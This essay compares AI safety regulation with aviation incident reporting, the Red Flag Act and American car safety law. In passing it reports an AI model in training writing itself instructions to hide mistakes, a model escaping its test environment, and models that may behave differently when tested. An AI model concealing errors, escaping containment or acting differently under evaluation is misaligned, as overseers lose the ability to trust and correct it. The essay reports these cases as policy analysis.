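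The 72 days are a bigger problem for the comparison with aviation than the nine. Near-miss reporting depends on somebody having been there. Nobody was there in Philadelphia, and the only record of the incident was a stored transcript among a great many others. AI companies need to find their incidents before they can report them, so a reporting system for AI has to require them to look for incidents.

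### What the new laws require

Lawmakers have started to require reports. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to comply.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
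| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | State emergency services office | State officials | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

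New York's deadline for reporting an incident is a fifth as long as California's. Reporting the Philadelphia tip nine days after discovery would meet California's deadline but miss New York's by about six days. However, the tip would almost certainly not count as a reportable incident in California, where the law covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developers in ways that make catastrophe materially more likely. Both deadlines start only once a company knows about an incident, so the 72 days before discovery would violate neither.

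These laws are closer to aviation's duty to report accidents than to NASA's scheme, a separate and much larger system that collects mistakes that hurt nobody. AI has only the beginnings of such a system. OpenAI has published a framework for disclosing incidents, which is meant to release information before the company has worked out the cause, as a preliminary crash report does. *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, from Romania's Mediafax, lists the first six reports under the framework. In one, a model in training wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI found behaviour of that kind in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from one model's training and 0.27% of those from a newer model's. An air-safety analyst could work with these rates because they have a denominator, but OpenAI chose what to count and when to publish.

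Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's AI safety law. The law may change, because in November 2026 the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices to influence rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

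Lawmakers are also borrowing audits from aviation. Companies still do much of their safety testing themselves, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Audits depend on a good standard to check against, and Regroup Playbook points out that no globally recognised one exists yet. A badly chosen standard could even do harm. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI market in which companies learn what raises their scores. Keeping test questions secret brought scores closer to what customers experienced on most tests, but moved them further from it on a few. The model was stylised, so this result is more a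 warning than a forecast. Aircraft designers don't face the problem in the same form, because an aeroplane that a company has optimised to pass a strength test is usually strong.

### Whether AI companies gain from each other's safety

Airlines share safety data partly because a crash at one airline frightens passengers away from flying in general, and because rivals may operate the same model of aircraft with the same hidden fault. They can also tell competitors about a safety problem, such as crews landing too fast in Denver, without revealing anything about their fares or routes.

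An AI company has more to lose than an airline by sharing details of its failures. A full account of how a model escaped from its test environment might reveal how the company trains its models, and would also show attackers how to reproduce the escape. Some AI companies advertise themselves as the safe choice, which airlines stopped doing. When one chatbot fails, a customer can quickly switch to another and may see no reason to distrust the new one.

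Still, the difference is one of degree. The incidents of 2026 have harmed the whole industry's reputation, and Anews reports that they led some insiders to call for stricter regulation across the industry. Companies also use similar training methods, so a fault in one model is a reason to look for it in the others. If OpenAI finds that rewarding a certain kind of test success teaches models to break rules, Anthropic would benefit from knowing, and so would the owners of websites that Anthropic's models visit. Those owners get most of the benefit but have no say in whether companies share what they find, which is a good argument for requiring companies to share it.

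Protection from blame would also need to be narrower for AI than it is in aviation. Regroup Playbook proposes letting AI companies report honest mistakes without fear that the reports will end up in court, and punishing only gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. This seems right for individual engineers. But NASA's promise mainly covers people such as pilots, who would die in the crashes they are helping to prevent. A company that releases a model too early in order to beat a rival mostly risks other people's safety, and a general amnesty would remove one of the few penalties it faces. Lawmakers could protect employees who report mistakes and still hold companies liable for the harm.

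### Paris, Chicago and an agency for AI

Aircraft cross borders, so national rules were not enough. The Paris Convention of 1919 set some of the first international rules, including ones on certificates for aircraft and crews. The United States signed it but never ratified it. In late 1944 more than 50 countries sent delegates to Chicago to write a replacement.

Regroup Playbook's account of that conference is the best part of its argument. The Americans had most of the world's transport aircraft and wanted open skies. The British feared that American airlines would dominate, and wanted an international body to share out routes and control fares. They never settled this, and countries have mostly traded landing rights in separate deals since. But as Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and an American delegate, put it, "everybody is against bad weather", and the technical committees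 meanwhile agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947. ICAO publishes standards, now in 19 annexes, and each country writes them into its own law and enforces them. ICAO has no inspectors who can ground an airliner. A country that can't meet a standard has to tell the others. Countries face pressure to comply because other governments may refuse aircraft whose certificates fall below the common minimum, and an airline that can't land abroad loses its international business.

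The essay proposes the same split for AI, with a worldwide agreement on safety and separate deals on commercial disputes such as export controls. But in 1944 the safety rules didn't decide who won the commercial contest. A standard format for weather reports helped British and American airlines equally. A rule that limits how capable a model may be, or how fast companies may improve it, affects the leader and the followers differently, so governments will treat it as part of the contest, as they already do. Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because China might overtake the United States, and China has warned against "fearmongering". Alan Tan, an aviation law expert at the National University of Singapore, also told The Straits Times that nobody disputes the need for aircraft safety, but there is little agreement on how much priority AI safety should get.

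Some AI subjects are closer to bad weather, in that rival countries can work on them together without giving up an advantage. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, another Singaporean minister, named evaluation, incident reporting and communication as areas where countries with different rules could agree. Washington and Beijing could share definitions of an incident without either losing its lead. Regroup Playbook reports that Germany and Singapore both proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting at the UN in September.

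Landing rights are harder to adapt to AI. An airliner has to land at an airport, where an official can inspect its papers, but a developer can serve users abroad from a data centre at home, and anyone can copy a model whose weights have been published. Governments in a large market such as the European Union can still fine a company that does business there or shut it out, which gives them some control over the biggest developers but almost none over downloaded copies of a model.

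ICAO had been setting standards for more than twenty years when the Soviet Union, which had stayed away from the Chicago conference, joined in 1970. An AI agency might not need every power to join at the start either. But the Soviet delay did little harm to passengers elsewhere because a badly maintained Soviet airliner was mainly a danger to the people in it. If the worst fears about AI are right, a country that stayed outside an AI agreement for twenty years could endanger everyone else.

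## The British Red Flag Act as a warning against early regulation

Parliament passed the Red Flag Act in 1865, about twenty years before Carl Benz built his car, and by the time he built it, English law no longer required the flag. Yet the Act is the usual example of rules that crippled an industry, in contrast to aviation, the usual example of safety rules that helped one. Opponents of early AI regulation often tell the common version of the story, in which frightened Victorian lawmakers saw the first motor cars and made each one drive slowly behind a man with a red flag, and Britain lost the car industry to its rivals.

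### The story as people tell it about AI

In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that regulators focus on dangers they already understand. They knew about runaway horses, so they slowed cars down, although a trained driver controlled a car better than anyone could control a horse. She thinks the flag also gave people a false sense of security, because those who relied on it never learned to watch for fast traffic. She fears that AI rules will likewise address familiar risks, delaying the benefits without preventing the real harm.

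According to a 2025 Times column carried by Human Progress, a website that promotes economic and technological optimism, the horse-drawn carriage and railway lobbies backed the Red Flag Act out of self-interest and used safety as an excuse. The column compares them with politicians who want to hold back AI and driverless cars to protect jobs.

In *The red flag for AI?*, Matt Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, objects more narrowly to rules that make a person review an AI's decision before it takes effect. An AI that waits for human approval can go no faster than the human, just as a car behind a walker can go no faster than the walker. His comparison could hold even if the Act did little damage to British industry. The other two comparisons depend much more on who wanted the law and what it did.

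### The campaign behind the 1865 Act

Britain had steam vehicles on its roads long before it had cars. In one month of 1836, Walter Hancock's steam carriage made 158 trips across London and carried 2,980 passengers. Services like his died out, and by the 1860s most of the engines on the roads were heavy machines that hauled loads or worked on farms.

The UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861* let these engines travel at 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns, according to the motoring historian Anthony Bird, quoted by Brass Car Era. It also let people who disliked the engines ask the government to ban them from local roads in the daytime. John Agnew, a former medical physicist who studied the dispute, found that from 1862 these bans increasingly obstructed steam ploughing. Where a ban applied, a farmer couldn't drive an engine along the road to the next field in daylight. The Home Secretary,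 Sir George Grey, asked the local chief constable to check each complaint and felt bound to impose a ban if the constable confirmed it, although one critic doubted whether a certain chief constable had ever seen an engine.

Engine users campaigned against the bans, and a delegation took their case to Grey in early 1865. That March, three MPs introduced the bill that became the Red Flag Act. Thomas Aveling, a Kent engine maker involved in the dispute, then published a 32-page guide explaining the new law to owners and drivers.

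The flag therefore seems to have been part of a compromise. The lobbyists Agnew describes wanted to use engines in daylight, and the walker was there to reassure everyone else. Railway and carriage companies may also have lobbied for a new law, as The Independent (2015) reports. The compromise didn't hold everywhere, and by the end of 1865 five places, including London and Cambridge, had new orders restricting engines. One of these orders allowed engines to move only between 3 and 8 in the morning.

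The engines were also a real danger. In the Commons debate, Grey mentioned fatal accidents, and another MP described engines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. MPs proposed having someone walk ahead of each engine, at distances ranging from immediately in front to 100 yards. One MP argued that in London an engine moving at 10 mph would obstruct traffic less than one moving at 2 mph. The final Act required a crew of three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, and signal the driver to stop if a horse looked likely to take fright. The Act also cut the speed limits to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns.

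Howell's account of the lawmakers' reasoning doesn't fit this history. They were responding to a problem they could already see, large steam engines frightening horses on narrow roads, rather than applying old fears about horses to the motor car.

### How the law caught cars

The Act applied to any road vehicle "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", as quoted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. A petrol car therefore counted as a locomotive, although nobody in Parliament had seen one when the Act passed.

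| Act | Speed limit | Person in front | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph, or 5 in towns | None | Daytime bans on some local roads |
| 1865 | 4 mph, or 2 in towns | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | Crew of three |
| 1878 (England) | Unchanged | At least 20 yards ahead, with no flag | Local authorities could bar engines for up to eight hours a day |
| 1896 | 14 mph for vehicles under three tons | None for those vehicles | A bell, and a lamp at night |

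Complaints about the 1865 rules reached Parliament throughout the 1870s, as T. R. Nicholson describes in *The Birth of the British Motor Car* (1982). The UK Parliament's *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* then dropped the flag from the general rule in England and had the walker help horses past the engine instead. Local authorities could still insist on a flag, but the law didn't specify its size, according to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023). Henry Hewetson, who represented Benz in England, made a flag from a pencil and one inch of red ribbon for his young son to carry, which enraged the police.

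In January 1896 a policeman in Kent caught Walter Arnold driving a Benz at about 8 mph, four times the limit. IET's *The not quite so fast and the furious* recounts his defence that the 1865 Act couldn't apply to a type of vehicle that hadn't existed in 1865. His lawyer added that the government had admitted the law wasn't meant for such carriages. The magistrates replied that future legislation was not their business, and convicted him. He paid about £4 in fines and costs. One charge was that nobody was walking in front of the car, but Motor Sport's *Red Flag* points out that the policeman didn't mention a flag.

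Parliament was already considering reform. Hansard, its official record, shows that a bill to free cars from the old rules reached the Commons in June 1895. The bill's sponsor said that a petrol carriage had won a run between Paris and Bordeaux, and that such vehicles frightened horses no more than ordinary traffic did. The government fell within days, but its successor adopted the bill, which became law 14 months after it was introduced.

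The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* did not repeal the older Acts. It exempted vehicles that weighed less than three tons, pulled no more than one other vehicle and gave off no visible smoke or vapour. It also let a government department set a speed limit below 14 mph, and the department chose 12 mph. Heavier engines remained subject to the 1878 rule requiring a person to walk ahead until Parliament repealed it in 1898. Their speed limit lasted longer. In 1903, the driver of a government steam engine at Aldershot faced a charge of exceeding the 2 mph limit set in 1865. The judges in the case, *Cooper v Hawkins*, found that the limit didn't bind the Crown.

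### Whether the law explains Britain's late start

In 1895 Britain had perhaps six cars and no carmaker of its own, according to Autocar. Hansard records that Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the 1896 bill, told the Commons that England was "greatly behind other countries" and blamed the law.

The economic historian James Foreman-Peck (2019), in *An American and European Technological Difference*, agrees that the law mattered, arguing that the British industry was held back first by safety legislation and then by patents. His *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* explains how this could happen. Entrepreneurs have little reason to develop a product when the law has nearly closed the market for it, and by the time the market opens, foreign rivals are ahead. In the French road races he studied, average speeds rose from about 12 mph in 1895 to 31 mph in 1900.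 Even after 1896, British makers couldn't legally test a car at 31 mph on public roads.

His own comparison with Germany suggests that the law was only part of the cause. German officials thought the railways were good enough and restricted road vehicles, so Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles in 1900. Benz still made about 600 cars that year. The German firm invented the car and sold it abroad despite the restricted home market. However, Germany let Benz run cars in Mannheim, and being able to test on the road may have mattered more than the number of customers at home.

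France had advantages that had little to do with car law, such as unusually good roads, which a centralised state had built partly for defence. Other historians have given the Red Flag Act little weight and pointed to British engineering instead. They argue that cheap coal and skill with steam slowed the development of petrol engines, that large engineering firms stayed out of the car business, and that those who entered it cared more about technical quality than efficient production.

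Problems of money and management also continued after the law changed. The promoter Harry Lawson bought up patents, hoping to control the industry. In a 1900 paper quoted by Veteran Car Run, the motoring pioneer John Scott Montagu said these patents had "little or no value", and he also blamed unsound finance and company boards without practical motorists. Even so, by Foreman-Peck's count, 334 British makers entered the car business between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 French and 94 German makers.

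The Act seems to have delayed British cars by only a few years. The common claim of thirty years can't be right, because nobody had a practical car for the first twenty of them. *The growth of motor traffic*, part of the 1963 government report *Traffic in Towns*, repeats the usual story about the flag but puts the delay at "a few years". By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles.

The Act may also have discouraged someone from inventing a light steam car in the 1870s. Foreman-Peck thinks the incentive to invent was much weaker in Britain until 1896. But the steam cars that later succeeded needed liquid fuel, better metals and rubber tyres, which were not all available until near the end of the century. Traction engines, which could do useful work at 4 mph, spread despite the Act. Perhaps 8,000 of them hauled threshing machines around Britain in the 1890s.

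Supporters of early AI rules can fairly say that Britain recovered from this mistake, and that an AI disaster might not allow a recovery. Opponents can reply that a few years is a long time in AI, so a country that shut itself out for as long as Britain did might fall much further behind. The damage would depend on what the rules stopped. Britain stopped almost all ordinary use of cars on public roads, including the driving that makers needed to improve them. Most proposed AI laws would restrict far less than that.

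### Broad definitions and narrow requirements

The Act's definition of a locomotive was very broad, but broad definitions often age well. The 1919 rule that aircraft needed certificates of airworthiness still made sense when airliners had jet engines. In *Cannan v Earl of Abingdon* (1900), a judge ruled that a bicycle counted as a "carriage" under an old Act setting tolls for a bridge over the Thames, though he accepted that its framers had never imagined a bicycle. The ruling did little harm to cycling, since it only meant that a cyclist had to pay a toll.

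The Red Flag Act did more harm because it combined a broad definition with a specific requirement. Requiring a person to walk 60 yards ahead made some sense for a 12-ton engine among horses, but the law applied this rule to every vehicle not pulled by an animal. A duty to keep the vehicle under control and stop for frightened horses would have suited a Benz car as well as a traction engine.

Vague legal duties can fail too. The US Steamboat Act of 1838 made inspectors check that boilers were safe and required boats to carry "suitable" lifeboats, without defining either word. Standards varied between inspectors. In July 1852 the Henry Clay burned on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later. Even the new law didn't prevent the explosion of the badly repaired and overloaded Sultana in April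 1865, which killed more than 1,700 people ten weeks before the Red Flag Act became law. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

### SB 1047 and computing thresholds

A law review note published in 2026 uses the steamboats and the Red Flag Act to criticise SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models. The bill would have made developers assess the risk of catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

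The note draws the usual lesson from the Red Flag Act, that rules imposed too hard and too early can do more damage than the technology. It repeats the claim that the Acts lost Britain its early lead in cars, but explicitly does not argue that the claim is true. The comparison with SB 1047 is also strained, because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would not have slowed them nearly as much as the Acts slowed cars, which were held to walking pace. The note's objection to the bill's thresholds is much stronger.

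SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations *and* cost more than $100 million. In 2024 the two thresholds covered roughly the same models, but computing gets cheaper. One projection put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have dropped below $100 million in about 16 months, and a model of exactly that size would then have fallen outside the law. Officials could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but not the cost threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, used about 3% of the computing threshold but outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

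SB 1047 would soon have missed models it was meant to cover, the opposite of what happened with the Red Flag Act, which applied to machines that legislators had never meant to include. A threshold based on computing alone is more likely to repeat the Red Flag Act's problem. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. If costs kept falling fivefold every five years, a 10²⁶ training run would cost about $1.2 million by 2039. A law written for the largest AI companies would then apply to models that a small firm could afford to train. SB 53 partly avoids this by limiting its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

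Parliament could sort vehicles by weight because a one-ton car was less dangerous to a road full of horses than a 14-ton engine. Lawmakers can't sort AI models as easily. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a cheap model in 2039 could be more dangerous than the expensive 2024 model that the threshold was meant to catch. To address this, an early version of SB 1047 also covered any model expected to perform as well as those above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause after industry pressure. The clause would have matched the rules more closely to the danger, but it would have required someone to measure what a model can do, which is hard when models may behave differently during tests.

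A more modest remedy is to let officials adjust a threshold, as the 1896 Act did with the speed limit. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold. An expiry date may help less than it seems to, because legislators can renew an outdated rule along with a batch of others, with little thought about whether anyone still needs it. The 1865 Act appears to have been temporary, since the index to Hansard lists it in debates on bills to continue expiring laws in 1897, 1902 and 1912.

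### Human review as the man with the flag

Palmer identifies the same cause in both cases, a machine that has to keep pace with a person. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision would get through 240 in an eight-hour day, so a system that makes a million decisions a day would need more than 4,000 reviewers. At that scale, a company would either give up most of the benefit of automation or tell its reviewers to approve everything quickly.

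Palmer acknowledges that the legal requirements formally cover only certain significant decisions, but he complains that guidance, purchasing standards and company policies extend them much further. He would keep human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone, with a reviewer who can hear the person and change the outcome. For the rest, he proposes testing before release, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and checks by a different AI model. Those checks work only if the second model doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

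The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, takes the stricter view that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can challenge a decision only after it has affected them. This objection is strong when the decision stops someone's medical treatment, but weak when it misfiles an expense claim that a clerk can correct the next day. Much of the disagreement would disappear if rules required advance review only where a mistake would be hard to undo.

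Even then, reviewers may stop being useful as the systems or their surroundings change, just as walkers had less to do once engines no longer frightened horses. Companies can check for this by recording how often reviewers overturn an AI's decision and how often they turn out to be right.

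## American cars from 1899 to 1966 as a warning against late regulation

Americans bought cars for nearly seventy years before cars had to meet any federal safety standard. By the end of 1966, road crashes had killed about 1.5 million people in the United States. People who want AI rules soon cite this history to argue that governments shouldn't wait for a similar death toll before regulating AI.

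Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a May 2026 blog essay, describes how industries tend to respond to a proposed safety rule. Companies deny the harm, then say nobody knows enough to regulate yet, and then say customers will pay for safety if they want it. Once the rule is in force, they find it tolerable. The essay argues that the history of seat belts shows this pattern and that technology companies will probably repeat it, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who says the market will make AI safe.

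But companies raise the same objections to bad rules. Federal regulators required most 1974 cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in October 1974.

The essay's other main example, the sedative thalidomide, is better evidence for regulating early. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs for the US government, kept asking the manufacturer for more data and never approved the drug. It harmed at least 10,000 children in countries that did approve it. Kelsey could refuse because American law already required companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. Cars had no such law, so their history can only show the harm done without one.

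*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, makes a more careful argument from seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the federal government didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. The report says such a delay would be far too long for AI, which changes many times faster. It also says the comparison is imperfect, because a country can regulate the cars on its own roads more easily than software from abroad, and because people can reduce the danger of driving by buckling up but can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

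The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) describes late regulation as normal, with examples from gold mining to banking. It also reports that Dario Amodei wants binding AI rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Those rules differ, because a new drug or airliner needs government approval before sale, while American carmakers certify their own cars.

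### The fight over the streets

In the early twentieth century, American law gave pedestrians at least as much right to the street as drivers had. People crossed wherever they liked, and children played in the road. In 1914 the chamber of commerce in Rome, New York, asked residents not to manicure their nails on the streetcar tracks. The historian Peter Norton describes how cars changed this in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*.

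Road deaths rose from about 1,600 in 1910 to nearly 21,000 in 1925, and city people mostly blamed drivers. A New York judge said in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw, and juries usually sided with pedestrians. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Pedestrians Ruled the Streets* describes a 1922 safety parade in New York in which 10,000 children marched, including a separate group of 1,054 who represented people killed in accidents the year before.

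Some people wanted to limit cars themselves with speed governors, devices that keep a car from exceeding a set speed. In Cincinnati in 1923, about 42,000 people signed a petition to hold every car in the city to 25 mph. Car dealers campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

Carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs, who called themselves "motordom", tried to shift the blame to pedestrians. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that bad publicity could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions". He wanted to persuade people that streets were for vehicles. Motordom popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people to cross at corners, and the carmaker Packard entered a giant tombstone for "Mr. J. Walker" in a Detroit parade. Norton concludes that motordom had redefined the city street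 by 1930.

Norton makes a good case that the industry planned this, and he denies that it was a natural result of technical progress or the choice of a democratic majority. It is harder to say how much the plan achieved. About half of American households owned a car by the mid-1920s, so many people who resented drivers were becoming drivers. Pedestrians would probably have lost ground without any campaign, though perhaps less.

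In the 1920s, American cities and states had speed limits, licences and traffic courts, and many states regulated lamps and brakes. But no one was responsible for how well a car protected people in a crash.

### Decades of blaming the driver

Carmakers and motorists had themselves lobbied for national regulation in the first decade of the twentieth century, according to Martin Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005), a history written with the support of an institute funded by car insurers. Congress left the matter to the states, and the campaign faded as state laws became more alike.

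For the next fifty years, police, driving teachers and safety councils concentrated on better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful drivers. They generally believed that drivers caused almost every accident and that the car was as safe as its manufacturer could make it. A conference appointed by President Roosevelt disagreed in 1936, saying that engineering would protect drivers from their own mistakes better than law enforcement could. It asked carmakers to act voluntarily, but they ignored the request.

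The industry defended the older view well into the 1960s. *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore* (O'Shea, 2020) quotes a 1961 speech in which the president of General Motors (GM) called it "defeatism and wishful thinking" to give up on teaching drivers and design cars for harmless collisions instead. O'Shea also repeats the lawyer Ralph Nader's estimate that carmakers spent 23 cents per car on safety research and $700 per car on the yearly model change, which was mostly styling.

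Carmakers also believed that safety didn't sell, largely because of what happened to Ford. In 1956 Ford built its advertising around safety, with stronger door latches as standard and seat belts as an option. Buyers ordered far more belts than Ford had planned for, but Chevrolet outsold it, and Ford shifted its advertising away from safety. Some Ford executives thought they would have sold even fewer cars without the campaign. One year of sales couldn't show whether the campaign helped or hurt, because the two companies' cars differed in many other ways.

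The emphasis on drivers has returned in arguments about AI. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) says that cars became truly safe only when society insisted on training drivers, and that AI users likewise need training to know when to doubt a model. Such training may well help AI users, but this account of the history is nearly backwards, since driver training was widespread long before most cars had seat belts. O'Shea draws the opposite lesson, that people should be suspicious when an industry talks about individual responsibility.

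Both sides of the old argument were partly right, because they were answering different questions. Drivers did cause most crashes, but changing drivers wasn't necessarily the best way to prevent injuries.

### Crash research and the 1966 Act

Hugh DeHaven survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why. In 1942 he published a study of people who had lived through falls from 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that a person can briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity when the load acts across the body, and that better design could therefore save people in cars.

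At a given speed, how badly a crash injures someone depends mostly on the distance over which they stop. Someone who stops from speed v over a distance d undergoes an average deceleration of v²/2d. A head that hits a hard dashboard at 30 mph and stops within two inches decelerates at about 180 times gravity. If a belt and a crumpling car spread the stop over two feet, the deceleration is about 15 times gravity.

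DeHaven's group at Cornell University then helped the Indiana State Police record what injured people in crashes. The group's 1952 report linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown out of the car. Carmakers began to fit stronger door latches after a second report in 1954. In 1955, the American Medical Association asked the president to seek a national body to regulate car construction.

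William Haddon, a public health doctor, provided a theory for this work. He distinguished the crash from the "second collision", in which a person hits the inside of the car. He also argued that protection works best when it doesn't depend on people's cooperation. A padded dashboard, for example, protects even drivers who neglect to wear a seat belt.

Seat belts arrived before any federal rule required them in ordinary cars. After New York State passed a seat belt law, the big manufacturers announced in 1961 that all their 1962 cars would have belt anchorages, and they made front lap belts standard in 1964. This complicates Third Bit's claim that regulation, not the market, makes products safe, because manufacturers acted before there was a federal rule, though under pressure from one large state. California may be in a similar position now with its own AI law.

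In July 1965 a Senate subcommittee questioned GM's leaders on national television. Senator Robert Kennedy asked how much the company had spent on safety research the year before. They answered $1.2 million, against a profit of $1.7 billion, but GM later corrected the figure to $193 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 160, so GM had no settled idea of what counted as safety spending. An AI company's figure for safety spending calls for caution for the same reason.

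Nader, who had helped prepare the hearings, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* that autumn. His best-known chapter accused GM of selling the Chevrolet Corvair with a rear suspension that made its handling dangerous. Much of the rest explained the research of DeHaven and others to the public. GM hired private detectives to investigate him. *How Ralph Nader Changed Car Safety in America* (Daugherty, 2026) reports that after journalists exposed the investigation, GM's president apologised before the Senate and Nader became famous. GM later paid him $425,000 to settle his invasion-of-privacy lawsuit.

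Nader may have been wrong about the Corvair. In 1972 the government tested the early model and found that it handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. But the argument for a law didn't depend on the Corvair, because the crash research applied to all cars.

Both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966. It gave the federal government power to

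- set safety standards for new vehicles, which overrode any conflicting state standards,
- make manufacturers tell owners about safety defects, and
- carry out its own research and testing.

The standards had to specify how well a car performed, but designers could choose how to meet them. That avoided the Red Flag Act's mistake of fixing one precaution for every machine. The first standards applied to cars built from January 1968. They covered features such as seat belts, windscreens and collapsible steering columns, many of which the government already required in the cars it bought.

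The Act also undermines an argument against regulating AI. The Idaho State Journal's *The only thing we have to fear is government AI intervention itself* asks readers to imagine a federal committee with the power to decide which cars companies can build, and says the government made rules for the road but never took control of the automobile itself. That claim was roughly true until 1966. Since then the government has regulated the car itself without any such committee, and carmakers have kept bringing out new models every year.

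Nader recommended mostly technical fixes for car safety, and wrote that faults in vehicles were easier to analyse and correct than faults in people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says he presented car safety as a complex problem with no single solution, and warns AI researchers against relying on technical fixes. The warning is sensible, but Nader's example does little to support it.

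### The fatality rate before and after the Act

These figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,599 | 44.7 |
| 1920 | 12,155 | 25.5 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.1 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 10.9 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 36,399 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 |
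| 1970 | 53,816 | 4.9 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.3 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 32,999 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.2 |

The earliest rates are rough. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated miles driven until 1923, so the figures for earlier years must be later reconstructions.

The rate fell by 74% between 1923 and 1966, with no federal standards, and by 79% in the 43 years after 1966. It rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, then started to fall again. Because too many other things were changing, the similar long-term declines don't prove that the Act made little difference, and the reversal in the 1960s doesn't prove that it was decisive.

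*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015) separates the effects by starting with individual improvements. Charles Kahane worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that enforces the standards. Since 1975, its researchers have compared cars built just before a model gained a feature with cars built just after. Both groups travel on the same roads, and the injured go to the same hospitals, so most of any difference in deaths should come from the feature.

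Kahane then combines the results. Suppose 1,000 drivers without belts die in head-on crashes in cars of 1960 design.

| Feature added | Reduction in the remaining deaths | Deaths left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 |
| Collapsible steering column | 12.1% | 879 |
| Three-point belt, worn | 42% | 510 |
| Airbag | 25.3% | 381 |

The combined reduction is 62%, less than the 79% sum of the individual percentages, because each feature can save only people whom the earlier ones would not have saved. Kahane works backwards from the people who actually died to the number who would have died in older cars.

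By this method, vehicle improvements saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. They cut the risk of death by 56%, and other factors cut it by 57%. Together these left 19% of the 1960 risk per mile (0.44 × 0.43). The other factors include motorways, faster ambulances, better surgery, less drunk driving, and population changes such as the baby boomers growing out of their dangerous teenage years.

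The 1966 Act did not succeed quickly. By 1975, vehicle improvements had cut the risk by less than 10%, because many older cars were still on the road and many people didn't wear their seat belts. The only sudden gain from vehicle improvements came between 1984 and 1988, when states began to require seat belt use. Haddon was right that measures are weak when they depend on people's cooperation.

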